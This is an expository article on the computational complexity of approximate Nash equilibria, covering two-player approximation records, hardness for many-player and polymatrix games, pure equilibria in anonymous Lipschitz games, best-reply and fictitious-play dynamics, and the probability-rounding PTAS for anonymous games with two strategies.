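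A simple method published by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou in 2006 achieves an error of 1/2. It starts with any strategy for player 1, finds player 2's best response to it, and then finds player 1's best response to that. Player 2 plays her best response, and player 1 plays her original and new strategies with probability 1/2 each. Player 1's regret is at most 1/2, since half of her play is a best response. Player 2's strategy is a best response to player 1's original strategy and falls short by at most 1 against the new one, so her regret is also at most 1/2.

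Improvements came quickly until 2008, when Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts both mixtures to lower the larger of the two regrets, and when small adjustments stop helping, it builds a better profile from the strategies it has found. The record then stood for fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis refined the method to reach 1/3. (This and the newer records allow an extra error that can be as small as one likes.)

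Two papers from October 2026 went below 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reached about 0.3095 for all two-player games by adding new ways of mixing strategies to the Tsaknakis–Spirakis method. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (2026) cites a later refinement to 0.30919.

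Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, achieved an approximation of 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, for symmetric two-player games. Despite the symmetry, finding an exact equilibrium in which both players use the same mixed strategy is still PPAD-complete when there are many strategies.

Their starting point gives a short proof of the old 1/3 bound. Write U(s, t) for the payoff from playing s against t. In an auxiliary game, Row picks two strategies i and j, Column picks one strategy c, and Column pays Row U(i, c) − U(c, j). This game is zero-sum, so one can solve it exactly in polynomial time. Let v be the amount Row can guarantee herself on average.

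- Column has a mixture x that keeps Row's average to v or less. No strategy can then earn more than v above the lowest payoff that x ever gets, so if both players of the original game use x, their regret is at most v.
- Row has mixtures a for i and b for j with U(a, c) − U(c, b) ≥ v for every c. Averaging over c drawn from a gives U(a, a) ≥ U(a, b) + v, and averaging over c drawn from b gives U(a, b) ≥ U(b, b) + v. So U(a, a) is at least 2v, and if both players use a, their regret is at most 1 − 2v.

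The smaller of v and 1 − 2v is at most 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then improve a by repeatedly mixing in a strategy that limits what the best responses earn. Doing this once lowers the error to 0.323, and doing it thirteen times lowers it to 0.3. With further repetitions, the error approaches 1 − 1/√2.

### More players, larger errors

Known approximation guarantees get weaker as the number of players grows. For three players, the best known polynomial-time algorithm has error 1/2, and for any fixed number C of players there is an algorithm with error 1 − 1/C. No algorithm was known to guarantee a fixed error below 1 for every number of players.

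Deng and colleagues showed that, under ETH for PPAD, for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players C for which finding an ε-approximate equilibrium takes roughly quasi-polynomial time. This doesn't conflict with the two-player algorithms, because C depends on ε. The algorithm with error 1 − 1/C achieves error ε whenever C is at most 1/(1 − ε), so games that are hard at an error of 0.9 must have more than 10 players, and those hard at 0.99 must have more than 100. The number of players used in the proof grows faster than 1/(1 − ε).

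The proof starts from a two-player game that is hard at some small error. In the new game, each of the C players submits a list of profiles of the original game. The lists go through several rounds of scoring, and each round reduces the weight of low-scoring lists until a fixed fraction of the total weight is left. A player earns 1 if her list never loses weight, and 0 otherwise. After enough rounds, the average payoff is close to 0. But if the submitted lists do not yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game, there is a single list that would almost certainly never lose weight, so any player could earn nearly 1 by switching to it. A profile in which every player's regret is below 1 must therefore yield an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

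These games are symmetric and therefore anonymous, so equilibria can still be hard to compute in anonymous games with few players and many strategies.

### Many players with two strategies each

The sampling argument stops being useful as the number of players n grows, even if each has only two strategies. Each player still has a simple mixture, but the algorithm has to choose a mixture for every player, and the number of combinations is exponential in n.

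Rubinstein proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* that finding an equilibrium with a small constant error is PPAD-hard in such games, meaning that every problem in PPAD reduces to it. This holds even for polymatrix games, where a player's payoff is the sum of her payoffs from separate two-person games with her neighbours, and even when each player has two strategies and three neighbours. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos later showed that an error of 1/20 is small enough for hardness, and *Sharp Complexity Thresholds for Network Cournot Competition* (2026) uses this result to prove hardness for competing firms.

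For games where a player's payoff can be any function of a few neighbours' strategies, not only a sum over neighbours, the same four researchers found that the exact threshold is an error of 1/2. A player who plays each of two strategies with probability 1/2 loses half the difference between their payoffs, so the error is at most 1/2. Finding an approximate equilibrium with any fixed error below 1/2 is PPAD-hard.

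The time needed is probably close to exponential. Liu traces how a circuit of length M becomes a two-strategy polymatrix game with about M players, up to powers of log M, so ETH for PPAD implies a running time of 2^Ω̃(n) for some constant error. The problem remains PPAD-hard even if a certain small fraction of the players may have large regret. This follows from the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which OpenAI proved in September 2026. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) combined this conjecture with ETH for PPAD to derive lower bounds for two-player games when the allowed error shrinks as the game grows.

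Unlike general games, anonymous games with many players have a PTAS when there are two strategies or any other fixed number. The calculation in the copying game depends on who plays what, because W has to compare X with V, and V has to respond to W. In an anonymous game, W would see only how many of the others play 1, so she could not tell X's choice from V's or any other player's.

### Announcing an identity

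With enough strategies, the count can also show which player made which choice. Any game with n players and k strategies each can be turned into an anonymous game in which every player announces an identity along with her choice. The new game has nk strategies, each a pair such as "I am player 2, and I play heads". A player who announces a false identity earns 0. If everyone is truthful, each player earns (1 + U)/2, where U is her payoff in the original game. A truthful player earns 1/2 if somebody else lies.

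This game is anonymous because the count of announcements shows whether anybody else has lied, and each player's own payoff table can include her penalty for lying. Suppose player 1 wants to match player 2 and does not care about player 3. In the original game, she cannot tell from a count of one head and one tail from the other two players whether she has matched player 2. In the new game, the count contains "player 2, heads" and "player 3, tails", so she can.

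Lying always gives a player a payoff at least 1/2 lower than telling the truth, so nobody lies in an ε-well-supported equilibrium with ε below 1/2. The players' choices then form a 2ε-well-supported equilibrium of the original game, with the error doubled because the new payoffs halve every difference. If we bound only regret, players can lie occasionally, and these lies can add up over n players, so the argument needs a smaller error.

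For a fixed number of players, the new game is not much larger than the old one. If three players have 100 strategies each, each player has a million payoffs. Adding identities gives 300 strategies and 45,150 possible counts, or about 13.5 million payoffs per player. A two-player game doesn't need identities, because each player has only one opponent and the count shows what that opponent chose. Every two-player game is therefore anonymous once both players number their strategies from 1 to k, so the hardness results for two players apply directly to anonymous games.

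With 100 players and two strategies each, the new game has 200 strategies and about 10⁸¹ possible counts, too many to write out in a table. It still has a short rule if the original game has one, as polymatrix games do. An algorithm that worked from such rules, in time polynomial in both n and k, would find well-supported equilibria of Rubinstein's hard games at a constant error. A PTAS for a fixed number of strategies would not, because a game with more players than strategies has too few strategies to give every player an identity.

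## When can every player settle on a single strategy?

An old objection to mixed equilibria is that people seldom choose a road or a café by tossing a coin. Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, give this as the reason economists have long looked for classes of games that have pure equilibria. Matching pennies, in which each player's choice determines the other's entire payoff, has none. But an anonymous game in which each player has little effect on any other player's payoff always has a pure approximate equilibrium, and an algorithm can find one quickly when the number of strategies is fixed.

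### How much one person matters

To measure the distance between two counts, add up the differences in their entries. When one opponent switches strategy, one entry falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the count moves by a distance of 2. A game has Lipschitz constant λ if

|Uᵢ(a, h) − Uᵢ(a, h′)| ≤ λ · Σ_b |h_b − h′_b|

for every player i, every strategy a and all counts h and h′. One opponent's switch then changes a payoff by at most 2λ. With payoffs between 0 and 1, λ never needs to be larger than 1/2. It is that large in matching pennies and in the go-or-stay game, because a single opponent can change a payoff from 1 to 0.

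Suppose instead that 1,000 people, 400 followers and 600 contrarians, each choose between two cafés, A and B. A follower's payoff is the share of the other 999 people who choose the same café, and a contrarian's is the share who choose the other one. When one person switches cafés, everyone else's payoff changes by 1/999, so λ = 1/1998.

This game has no exact pure equilibrium either. A follower is content only in a café with more than 500 people, and only one café can hold that many, so all the followers must be in the same café, say A. There are only 400 followers, so A must also hold some contrarians, who would rather be in B. Every payoff is a multiple of 1/999, so in any pure profile somebody has a regret of at least 1/999, which is 2λ. In matching pennies the loser's regret is 1, which is also 2λ. An error of order λ is therefore unavoidable in general, as Daskalakis and Papadimitriou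 observed.

In the café game, an error of 2λ is also enough. Suppose each café has 200 followers and 300 contrarians. Each person then shares her café with 499 others, while 500 people are in the other café. The contrarians have no reason to move, and a follower could gain only 1/999, or about 0.001, by moving.

### Finding a count that reproduces itself

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved in 2007 that every anonymous game has a pure ε-approximate equilibrium with ε = O(k²λ). The bound does not depend on the number of players. Their proof sets the last player aside, so that the remaining n − 1 players form a count of the same size as those in the payoff tables, and then goes as follows:

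1. For each count x, ask each of the n − 1 players which strategy would be best for her if her opponents produced x. (Ties go to the lowest-numbered strategy.) The answers form another count, φ(x). If φ(x) = x, then everybody can play her answer, because each player faces almost exactly the count she was responding to.
2. Often no whole-number count has this property, so extend φ to fractional counts. Each fractional count lies in a small cell whose corners are neighbouring whole-number counts, and it is a weighted average of those corners. Define its value as the same weighted average of the values at the corners. With a consistent choice of weights, the extended function is continuous.
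3. By Brouwer's theorem, the extended function has a fixed point x*. This means that x* is a weighted average of the best-response counts φ(x¹), φ(x²) and so on, where x¹, x², … are the corners of its own cell.
4. A cell can have 2^(k−1) corners. But the entries of a count add up to n − 1, so counts live in a space of k − 1 dimensions, and there, by a theorem of Carathéodory, any average of points is an average of at most k of them. So x* = γ₁φ(x¹) + … + γ_kφ(xᵏ), with weights that add up to 1.
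5. Start with everybody playing her best response to x¹. For each other corner xʲ, move a fraction γⱼ of the players whose best response to xʲ is different. This brings the count close to x*.

In the café game, we first set one contrarian aside. If 500 or more of the remaining 999 people are in A, the followers answer A and the contrarians answer B, so φ puts 400 people in A. If 499 or fewer are in A, the answers are reversed and φ puts 599 people there. No whole number is a fixed point of φ, but 499.5 is, because it is halfway between 499 and 500 and is also the average of 599 and 400. So half of the followers move from A to B, and half of the contrarians, rounded down to 299, move from B to A, leaving 499 people in A and 500 in B. The last contrarian joins A, the emptier café, which produces the even split described earlier.

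Step 5 is harder with more strategies, because the same player may have to make different moves at two corners. Suppose there are three strategies and the three weights are each 1/3. Suppose also that six players who start on strategy 1 would move to strategy 2 in response to x² and to strategy 3 in response to x³. The proof requires two of them on strategy 2 and two others on strategy 3, so six players are enough.

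Hall's theorem extends this to any number of strategies. It guarantees that different players can fill all the places if every set of target strategies has no more places than players eligible for at least one strategy in the set. The number of places in such a set is at most a weighted sum, over the corners, of the number of players who would move there at each corner. The number at each corner cannot exceed the number of eligible players, and the weights add up to at most 1, so the condition holds.

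The remaining task is to add up the errors. Two corners of a cell are at most 2k apart, so a best response to one is within 4kλ of the best response to another. Rounding down loses less than one move for each pair of strategies, which puts the final count within 2k² of x*, and x* is within 2k of x¹. Finally, each player's opponents include the player who was set aside but not herself, which adds a distance of at most 2. The payoffs of her current strategy and of her best alternative can each change by λ times the total distance, so her regret is at most

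4kλ + 2(2k² + 2k + 2)λ = 4(k + 1)²λ.

The last player has no regret, because she chooses after everyone else. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou count more loosely, but their bound also grows with k². For the café game the formula gives 36λ, or about 0.018, which is 18 times the necessary regret.

### Searching over counts

An algorithm can try every possible count instead of finding x*. For each count y, it tests whether some pure ε-approximate equilibrium has exactly y_a players on each strategy a. If player i uses strategy a, her opponents' count is y with one player removed from a. The algorithm looks up her payoffs at that count and marks a as acceptable to her if no other strategy would raise her payoff by more than ε. It then tries to assign every player an acceptable strategy, with exactly y_a players on each a.

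This is a maximum-flow problem, for which fast algorithms exist. One unit flows into each player, then to one of her acceptable strategies, and then out through that strategy, which can carry at most y_a units. If all n units get through, the flow gives an equilibrium. The café game has 1,001 counts to test, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pure profiles. Cheng and colleagues put the total time at about n + k times the size of the game's description, ignoring logarithmic factors.

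With ε = 0, the same search decides whether a game has an exact pure equilibrium, a problem that Brandt, Fischer and Holzer also studied. For a fixed k, the search takes polynomial time. It needs no assumption about λ, which is used only to guarantee in advance that the search will find a pure profile with small regret.

### From k² to k

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured that the error could be reduced to O(kλ), and Azrieli and Shmaya proved it. They let each player divide herself among the strategies, for example half on A and half on B, and they compute payoffs as if the fractional total were a real count. This game has an equilibrium by the usual fixed-point argument. At this equilibrium, each player puts weight only on strategies that are best against the others' fractional total.

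Each player must then move to a single strategy without changing the total much. With two strategies, A and B, if two players are both mixing, one can shift weight towards A and the other towards B by equal amounts until one of them plays a single strategy. This leaves the total unchanged. Repeating it leaves at most one player mixing, and she can pick either strategy. For k strategies, the Shapley–Folkman theorem allows all but k − 1 players to settle on a strategy they were already using, without changing the total. Once the remaining players also pick a single strategy, the total has moved by at most 2(k − 1), compared with a distance of order k² in the 2007 proof.

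The resulting regret is at most 2k times the effect of one opponent's switch. In the café game this is 4/999, or about 0.004, instead of 0.018. According to *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (Goldberg and Katzman, 2022), the journal version of the 2007 work, *Approximate Nash equilibria in anonymous games* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2015), also has a bound of order kλ.

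None of these bounds is useful when λ is large. For the go-or-stay game, where λ = 1/2, they all exceed 1, and any profile at all has a regret of at most 1. (Making every player randomise a little can lower the Lipschitz constant of such a game, but the players then no longer use pure strategies.)

### Drawing lots once

Economists knew that pure equilibria exist in very large games long before anyone looked for algorithms to find them. As Azrieli and Shmaya recount, Schmeidler proved in 1973 that games with a continuum of players have exact pure equilibria, provided that payoffs depend only on the overall distribution of choices. In these games, no single player has any effect on the others. Rashid gave the first version of this result for large finite anonymous games in 1983, and Azrieli and Shmaya's proof follows his.

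Kalai used a simpler idea in 2004. Take a mixed equilibrium, let everybody draw her strategy once, and keep the result. If each player has little influence, the payoffs after the draw are probably close to what the players expected, so few regrets are large. Azrieli and Shmaya showed that this works without anonymity. A game has a pure ε-approximate equilibrium whenever one opponent's switch changes a payoff by at most

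ε / √(8n · ln(2kn)).

The limit on how much one player may change another's payoff becomes stricter as n grows. With 1,000 players, two strategies and ε = 0.1, it is 0.0004. If the game is anonymous, the limit is 0.025, whether there are 1,000 players or a million.

Without anonymity, one cannot do much better. Azrieli and Shmaya describe a game played on a square board of lamps. Half the players each have a switch that flips every lamp in one row, and the other half each have a switch that does the same for one column. Row players want their lamps on, and column players want theirs off. For some starting patterns, more than a third of the columns are badly unbalanced whatever the row players do. Column players can then do well, but only at the row players' expense, so some row player always wants to flip her switch. With payoffs from 0 to 1, no player's influence exceeds 30/√n, but when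 n is large, every pure profile leaves some player with a regret above 1/6.

Drawing lots can also fail in an anonymous game that has a pure equilibrium. Azrieli and Shmaya's example is a restaurant that people like to find busy but not crowded. In a town of 20,001 residents, eating out pays 1 if between 9,953 and 10,047 others do the same. Outside that range the payoff drops by about 0.1 per diner until it reaches 0. Staying at home pays a fixed amount slightly above 1/2, set so that everyone is indifferent if all the residents toss fair coins. The game has a simple pure equilibrium in which nobody goes out. Tossing coins is also an exact equilibrium, but more than 95% of the time it leaves somebody with regret above 1/4. Those at home regret staying in if the restaurant turns out pleasant, and the diners regret coming if it is too full or too empty.

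Goldberg and Katzman found that anonymity also matters for computation. They proved that finding a pure approximate equilibrium in polymatrix games with two strategies per player is PPAD-complete for certain combinations of ε and λ, even though one always exists. Their proof replaces each player of a hard polymatrix game with a population of players. The fraction of a population that chooses a strategy represents the probability that the original player uses it, so banning randomisation does not make the problem easier.

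### Exact pure equilibria under congestion

Some anonymous games have exact pure equilibria however large λ is. Milchtaich (1996) proved in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* that a game has an exact pure equilibrium if each player's payoff from a strategy depends only on how many people use that strategy, and falls as that number rises. The payoff may fall at different rates for different players. Drivers on parallel roads meet these conditions, but the followers in the café game do not, because they prefer a crowd.

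One can construct such an equilibrium by adding the players one at a time. Suppose the players already present are in equilibrium, and a newcomer chooses the road that is best for her. Only the drivers on that road are now worse off. If one of them wants to leave, she moves to her best road, which returns the old road to its previous number of drivers and adds one driver to the new road. Now only the drivers on the new road can want to leave, and so on.

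Nobody moves twice during this process. When a driver moves, she becomes the one extra driver on her new road, so it will never be more crowded than when she chose it. The other roads never fall below their original numbers, so none of them becomes more attractive to her. Each arrival therefore causes fewer than n moves, and all n arrivals together cause fewer than n².

This argument applies only when each strategy is a single road. In a network, a strategy is a whole route, and different routes can share some roads. Such games may have no pure equilibrium when drivers have different delay functions. *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even with two players.

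### Do players get there by themselves?

The simplest way for players to reach an equilibrium without an algorithm is to take turns switching to their best replies. Milchtaich showed that this process can cycle forever even in his congestion games, although from every starting point some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium.

The café game has no pure equilibrium, so the switching can never stop, but it can still keep regrets small. Suppose each café holds 500 people and then A gets slightly ahead. The contrarians in A now want to leave, and the followers in B want to move to A. If A holds f followers, it has about 500 − f contrarians, while B has 400 − f followers. About 100 more people therefore want to leave A than to enter it, so if people take turns at random, the numbers tend to drift back towards an even split.

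*Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games* (Babichenko, 2013) constructs a best-reply process for anonymous games with two strategies in which each player has little influence. The process reaches an approximate equilibrium within c · n · log n steps, for some constant c. This is fast, since picking players at random takes about n · ln n picks just to give everybody a turn. Players may later leave the approximate equilibria, but in the long run they spend at least a fraction 1 − e^(−c′n) of the time in them, for some constant c′ > 0. *Fast Convergence of Best-Reply Dynamics in Aggregative Games* extends this result to games where payoffs depend on an aggregate of everyone's choices, and proves that the nearly linear number of steps is the best possible.

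A player has to know her payoffs to find a best reply. Kash, Friedman and Halpern studied a simpler method, stage learning, in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*. Each player mostly sticks to one strategy for a while, occasionally tries others, and then adopts whichever gave the highest payoff. They showed that in large anonymous games stage learning converges efficiently to an equilibrium if best-reply dynamics do, and that having more players often helps.

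Players can also respond to the whole history of play instead of only the latest round. In fictitious play, each player records how often each opponent has used each strategy, and plays a best response to those frequencies. In *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games*, Kara and Başar (2025) propose that players count how many opponents use each strategy in a round, and record only how often each set of counts has occurred. With five players and three strategies, this reduces the number of payoffs each player must learn from 243 to 45.

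The two kinds of record can lead to different choices. Suppose two opponents in the go-or-stay game take turns, so exactly one of them goes each time. A player who records each opponent separately sees that each goes half the time. If she treats them as independent, she thinks there is a 1/4 chance that nobody will be there. A player who records counts sees that somebody has always gone, so she expects to earn nothing by going.

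In a polymatrix game this difference does not matter, because a player's payoff is a sum over her opponents and its average depends only on how often each of them uses each strategy. Kara and Başar proved that in anonymous polymatrix games both methods produce the same choices, so one converges to an equilibrium if and only if the other does. Ordinary fictitious play converges in zero-sum polymatrix games and in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching, so the aggregate version does too. The café game is polymatrix but is neither zero-sum nor a potential game, so the theorem does not show whether either method converges there. Kara and Başar leave the question open for anonymous games that are not polymatrix.

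When fictitious play converges, the frequencies of the players' choices approach an equilibrium, but that equilibrium can be mixed, so players need not settle on a single strategy. Kara and Başar simulated four players who each played rock-paper-scissors against all the others, with random noise in their payoffs and no prior knowledge of the rules. The frequencies came close to equilibrium faster when players recorded counts than when they recorded each opponent separately. The players kept changing their choices because the game's only equilibrium is for everyone to use each strategy one third of the time.

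## How does rounding probabilities give a polynomial-time algorithm for two strategies?

Searching over counts finds a pure approximate equilibrium whenever there is one, but matching pennies and many other anonymous games have none with a small error. In those games some players must randomise, and an algorithm cannot try every probability because there are infinitely many. In 2007, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou limited the search to probabilities that are multiples of 1/z, for a whole number z. With z = 10, a player may choose the first strategy with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The algorithm treats each of these mixtures as a pure strategy and searches over how many players use each one.

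The search is straightforward. Proving that it will find an approximate equilibrium is much harder, because many small changes in the players' probabilities could add up to a large change in how many players choose each strategy.

### From counts to payoffs

If rounding changes the distribution of the count that a player faces from P to Q, her expected payoff from each strategy changes by at most the total variation distance d(P, Q). The counts that become more likely gain a total probability of d(P, Q). Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so this gain raises her expected payoff by at most d(P, Q). The counts that become less likely lose the same total probability, which lowers it by at most d(P, Q).

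The gap between two strategies' expected payoffs can change by twice as much as either payoff does. Suppose a player's first strategy pays 1 if nobody else goes, and her second pays 1 if somebody does. If the chance that nobody else goes rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the first strategy's expected payoff rises by 0.1 and the second's falls by 0.1, so the gap changes by 0.2.

Suppose we round everybody's probabilities in an exact equilibrium so that the distribution of the count facing each player changes by at most d. Every strategy that was best for a player before rounding is still within 2d of the best afterward. If every player uses only strategies that she used before, the rounded profile is therefore a 2d-well-supported equilibrium. To meet this condition, rounding must not change the probabilities of players who use a pure strategy. A player who always goes might do much worse by staying,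 and rounding her probability of going from 1 to 0.9 would make her stay a tenth of the time.

### The search

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, set out the search in full while extending it to more strategies. For two strategies it goes as follows:

1. List the allowed mixtures: 0, 1/z, 2/z, …, 1.
2. Guess how many of the n players use each mixture. (To guess here means to try every possibility in turn.)
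3. For each player and each mixture on which the guess places somebody, suppose that she is one of the people using it. Remove one person from that mixture, and the rest of the guess describes her opponents. Build up the distribution of their count by adding them one at a time, and compute her two expected payoffs. If the mixture uses only strategies within ε of her best, draw an edge from the player to the mixture.
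4. Use maximum flow, as in the search for pure equilibria, to send each player along one of her edges to a mixture with room for her. If all n units get through, the result is an ε-well-supported equilibrium. Otherwise, go on to the next guess.

Adding opponents one at a time is dynamic programming, which saves the results of small problems and uses them to solve larger ones. Step 3 relies on anonymity because the distribution of the count depends only on how many opponents use each mixture, not on which opponents use it. The algorithm can therefore draw all the edges before assigning mixtures to players. If identities mattered, a player's payoffs would depend on an assignment the algorithm has not yet found.

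There are C(n + z, z) guesses, which is at most (n + 1)ᶻ and therefore polynomial in n for a fixed z. With 100 players and z = 10, there are about 5 × 10¹³ guesses, compared with 11¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁴, ways to assign each player a mixture. The probabilities in step 3 are fractions with denominators up to zⁿ⁻¹, but these have only about n · log₂ z binary digits, so the arithmetic takes polynomial time too.

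### Which edge disappears?

Suppose we change the go-or-stay game so that the third person always gets 0 from going. The other two still get 1 from going alone, and everyone still gets 1/2 from staying. With z = 10 and ε = 0.01, there are 286 guesses.

One guess is that one person stays for certain and two go with probability 0.5. If the third person were one of those two, her opponents would be one person who stays and one who goes with probability 0.5, so the chance that neither goes would be 1/2. In the original game, her payoff from going would be 1/2, the same as from staying, so she would have an edge to the mixture 0.5. In the altered game, her payoff from going is 0, so she loses that edge and cannot be one of the two. She keeps her edge to the mixture 0, because staying is her best strategy.

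The first two people have edges to both mixtures. In the original game any of the three could have taken the single place at 0, but now the third person must take it for all three units of flow to get through. She stays and the others each go with probability 0.5, which is an exact equilibrium of the altered game.

Another guess is that all three go with probability 0.3. Going then gives a payoff of 0.49 in the original game, just close enough to 0.5 for each person to have one edge. After the change, the third person has no edge, so only two units get through and the algorithm rejects the guess.

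### Why nearest rounding fails

The obvious way to round is to move each probability to the nearest multiple of 1/z. To bound the effect, we can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each player and say that she goes if the number is below her probability. Rounding changes her choice only if the number falls between her old and new probabilities, which happens with probability at most 1/(2z). The number of opponents who go changes only if at least one of them changes her choice, so for n − 1 opponents its distribution moves by at most (n − 1)/(2z).

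This method of comparing two random outcomes by generating both from the same random numbers is called coupling. It also shows that if rounding moves the count in one group by d₁ and in another by d₂, it moves the combined count by at most d₁ + d₂.

To reach an error of ε with this bound, z must be about n/ε. With 100 players and ε = 0.1, z is 990 and the search has about 10¹⁴⁴ guesses. In general, the number of guesses is exponential in n. For general games with two strategies, this is less of a problem than it seems. The payoff tables of such a game already have more than 2ⁿ entries, so an algorithm can afford to try every rounded profile. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou showed in 2008 that for any fixed number of strategies this takes time

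N^O(log((log N)/ε)),

where N is the size of the input. An anonymous game with two strategies has only 2n² payoffs, so the same amount of work is exponential in the size of its input.

A better analysis of nearest rounding would not help. Suppose each of n players goes with probability 1/n, where n is larger than 2z. Nearest rounding changes every player's probability to 0, so nobody goes. Before rounding, somebody went with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as n grows. The distance is therefore about 0.63 however fine the grid is, provided there are enough players.

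A better way to round this profile is to treat identical players differently. With 100 players and z = 10, let ten of them go with probability 0.1 and let the other 90 stay. The average number of people going is still 1, and the rest of the distribution is nearly right as well:

| Number going | 100 players at 0.01 | 10 players at 0.1, 90 at 0 | 100 players at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0.349 | 1 |
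| 1 | 0.370 | 0.387 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.194 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Distance from the first column | 0 | 0.027 | 0.634 |

Each player was randomising, so she was indifferent between going and staying. She therefore has little to gain by deviating from her new probability.

### Why not round at random?

Another option is to round each player's probability at random, independently of the others, to the multiple of 1/z just above or just below it, so that its expected value equals the original probability. This looks promising because the probability that exactly k players choose the first strategy also keeps its original value in expectation.

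But an algorithm needs a single rounding that keeps the probabilities of all the counts nearly right at once. With many players, the probability of any single count may be only of order 1/n, so even a tiny error can be large by comparison. Each probability is also a sum of products of the rounded values, sometimes with exponentially many terms. According to Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, proving that such sums stay close to their averages seems to require a z that grows polynomially with n, which would again make the search exponential. This is an obstacle to the natural proof, and they give no example of a profile for which random rounding fails.

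If each of the 100 players in the example above moves to 0.1 with probability 0.1, then 10 players move on average, but the actual number typically differs from 10 by about 3. The average number of people going is then off by about 0.3. Choosing exactly ten players to move removes this error.

### The 2007 rounding theorem

When people choose independently whether to go, possibly with different probabilities, the number who go follows a Poisson binomial distribution. Some loss from rounding is unavoidable, because two lists of probabilities produce the same distribution only if one reorders the other. *Sparse Covers for Sums of Indicators* (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2013) gives a short proof. If X is the number who go and pᵢ is the probability that person i goes, the average of (1 + s)^X is the product of the factors 1 + pᵢs, and the roots of this polynomial determine every non-zero pᵢ.

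The 2007 theorem limits the loss. For any probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and any z, there are multiples q₁, …, qₙ of 1/z such that each qᵢ is within O(1/z) of pᵢ and

d(count under p, count under q) = O(1/√z).

The same bound holds if any single player is left out. The algorithm needs this version because each player faces everyone's choices except her own. A small adjustment to the proof ensures that, after rounding, players use only strategies they used before. Most importantly, the bound does not depend on the number of players n, so the same grid works for any n.

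The proof compares the distributions of the counts before and after rounding with a third distribution that is close to both. It treats small, medium and large probabilities separately.

**Small probabilities.** When many people each do something with a small probability, the number who do it approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average μ and gives the number m a probability of e^(−μ)μᵐ/m!. A standard bound puts the distance between the count and the Poisson distribution with the same average at no more than

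Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ,

which is at most u if no probability exceeds u. So if the players' probabilities are small both before and after rounding, and their totals are nearly equal, the two counts are close to nearly the same Poisson distribution and hence to each other.

To keep the total of the players' probabilities nearly the same, the rounding procedure works upwards from 0 through the intervals between neighbouring multiples of 1/z. In each interval, it adds up how far the players' probabilities are above the lower multiple. Each player rounded up to the upper multiple uses 1/z of this sum, so the procedure rounds up as many players as the sum allows and rounds the rest down. It then adds the remainder to the next interval's sum.

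Suppose z = 10 and five players have probabilities 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.15. The first three exceed 0 by a total of 0.13, so one moves up to 0.1, two move down to 0, and 0.03 is left over. The last two exceed 0.1 by a total of 0.07. Adding the leftover 0.03 gives 0.10, so one moves up to 0.2 and the other down to 0.1. The five probabilities still sum to 0.4. In general, rounding changes the sum by less than 1/z.

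**Medium probabilities.** The Poisson distribution is a poor match for players who toss coins. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, always equals its mean, whereas a count has mean Σ pᵢ and variance Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For 100 fair coins these are 50 and 25. One can instead take a Poisson distribution with variance 25 and shift it upwards by 25, which gives it the right mean too. This is a translated Poisson distribution. Röllin proved that its distance from the count is at most

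(√(Σ pᵢ³(1 − pᵢ)) + 2) / Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

For 100 fair coins this is 0.18, and for 10,000 it is about 0.011.

Rounding now has to preserve the variance as well as the mean. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou use the same procedure as before but discard the leftover in each interval instead of carrying it on. This keeps the variance close to its original value but can shift the mean by up to 1/z per interval, or about 1/2 in total. The mean can shift that far only if nearly all of the z/2 intervals below 1/2 contain players. In that case the standard deviation is at least about √(z/12), so a shift of 1/2 is small by comparison.

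The translated Poisson approximation also fails if only a few players have medium probabilities, because the variance is then small. In this case the coupling argument is enough, because rounding changes each of these players' probabilities by at most 1/z, so m such players add at most m/z to the distance.

For players who go with probability above 1/2, the same argument works if we count those who stay instead of those who go. The errors from all the groups then add up.

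In the published proof, a probability is small if it is below about z^(−1/4), and a group is small if it has at most z^(3/4) players. With z = 10,000, these limits are 0.1 and 1,000 players. The Poisson error for small probabilities is then of order z^(−1/4), and so is the coupling error for a small group, since z^(3/4)/z = z^(−1/4). A larger group has a variance of at least about z^(3/4) · z^(−1/4) = √z, so its standard deviation is at least about z^(1/4), and the translated Poisson error is also of order z^(−1/4).

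This is weaker than the O(1/√z) in the theorem. The 2007 paper attributes the better exponent to "a more delicate argument", which it omits. The 2013 paper fully proves the part that the faster algorithm below needs.

### The running time

By Nash's theorem the game has an exact equilibrium. The algorithm does not need to know it, because rounding it produces a profile on the grid with error O(1/√z), and the search tries every possible division of the players among the grid's mixtures. For an error of ε, a z of order 1/ε² is enough. There are at most (n + 1)ᶻ guesses and each takes polynomial time for a fixed ε, so the total is

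n^O(1/ε²).

Chen and colleagues write the bound with an extra factor for the number of bits needed to describe the payoffs. The paper proves only the weaker exponent in full. With that exponent, z would have to be of order 1/ε⁴ and the algorithm would run in time n^O(1/ε⁴), so it would still be a PTAS.

### Few players randomise, or all randomise alike

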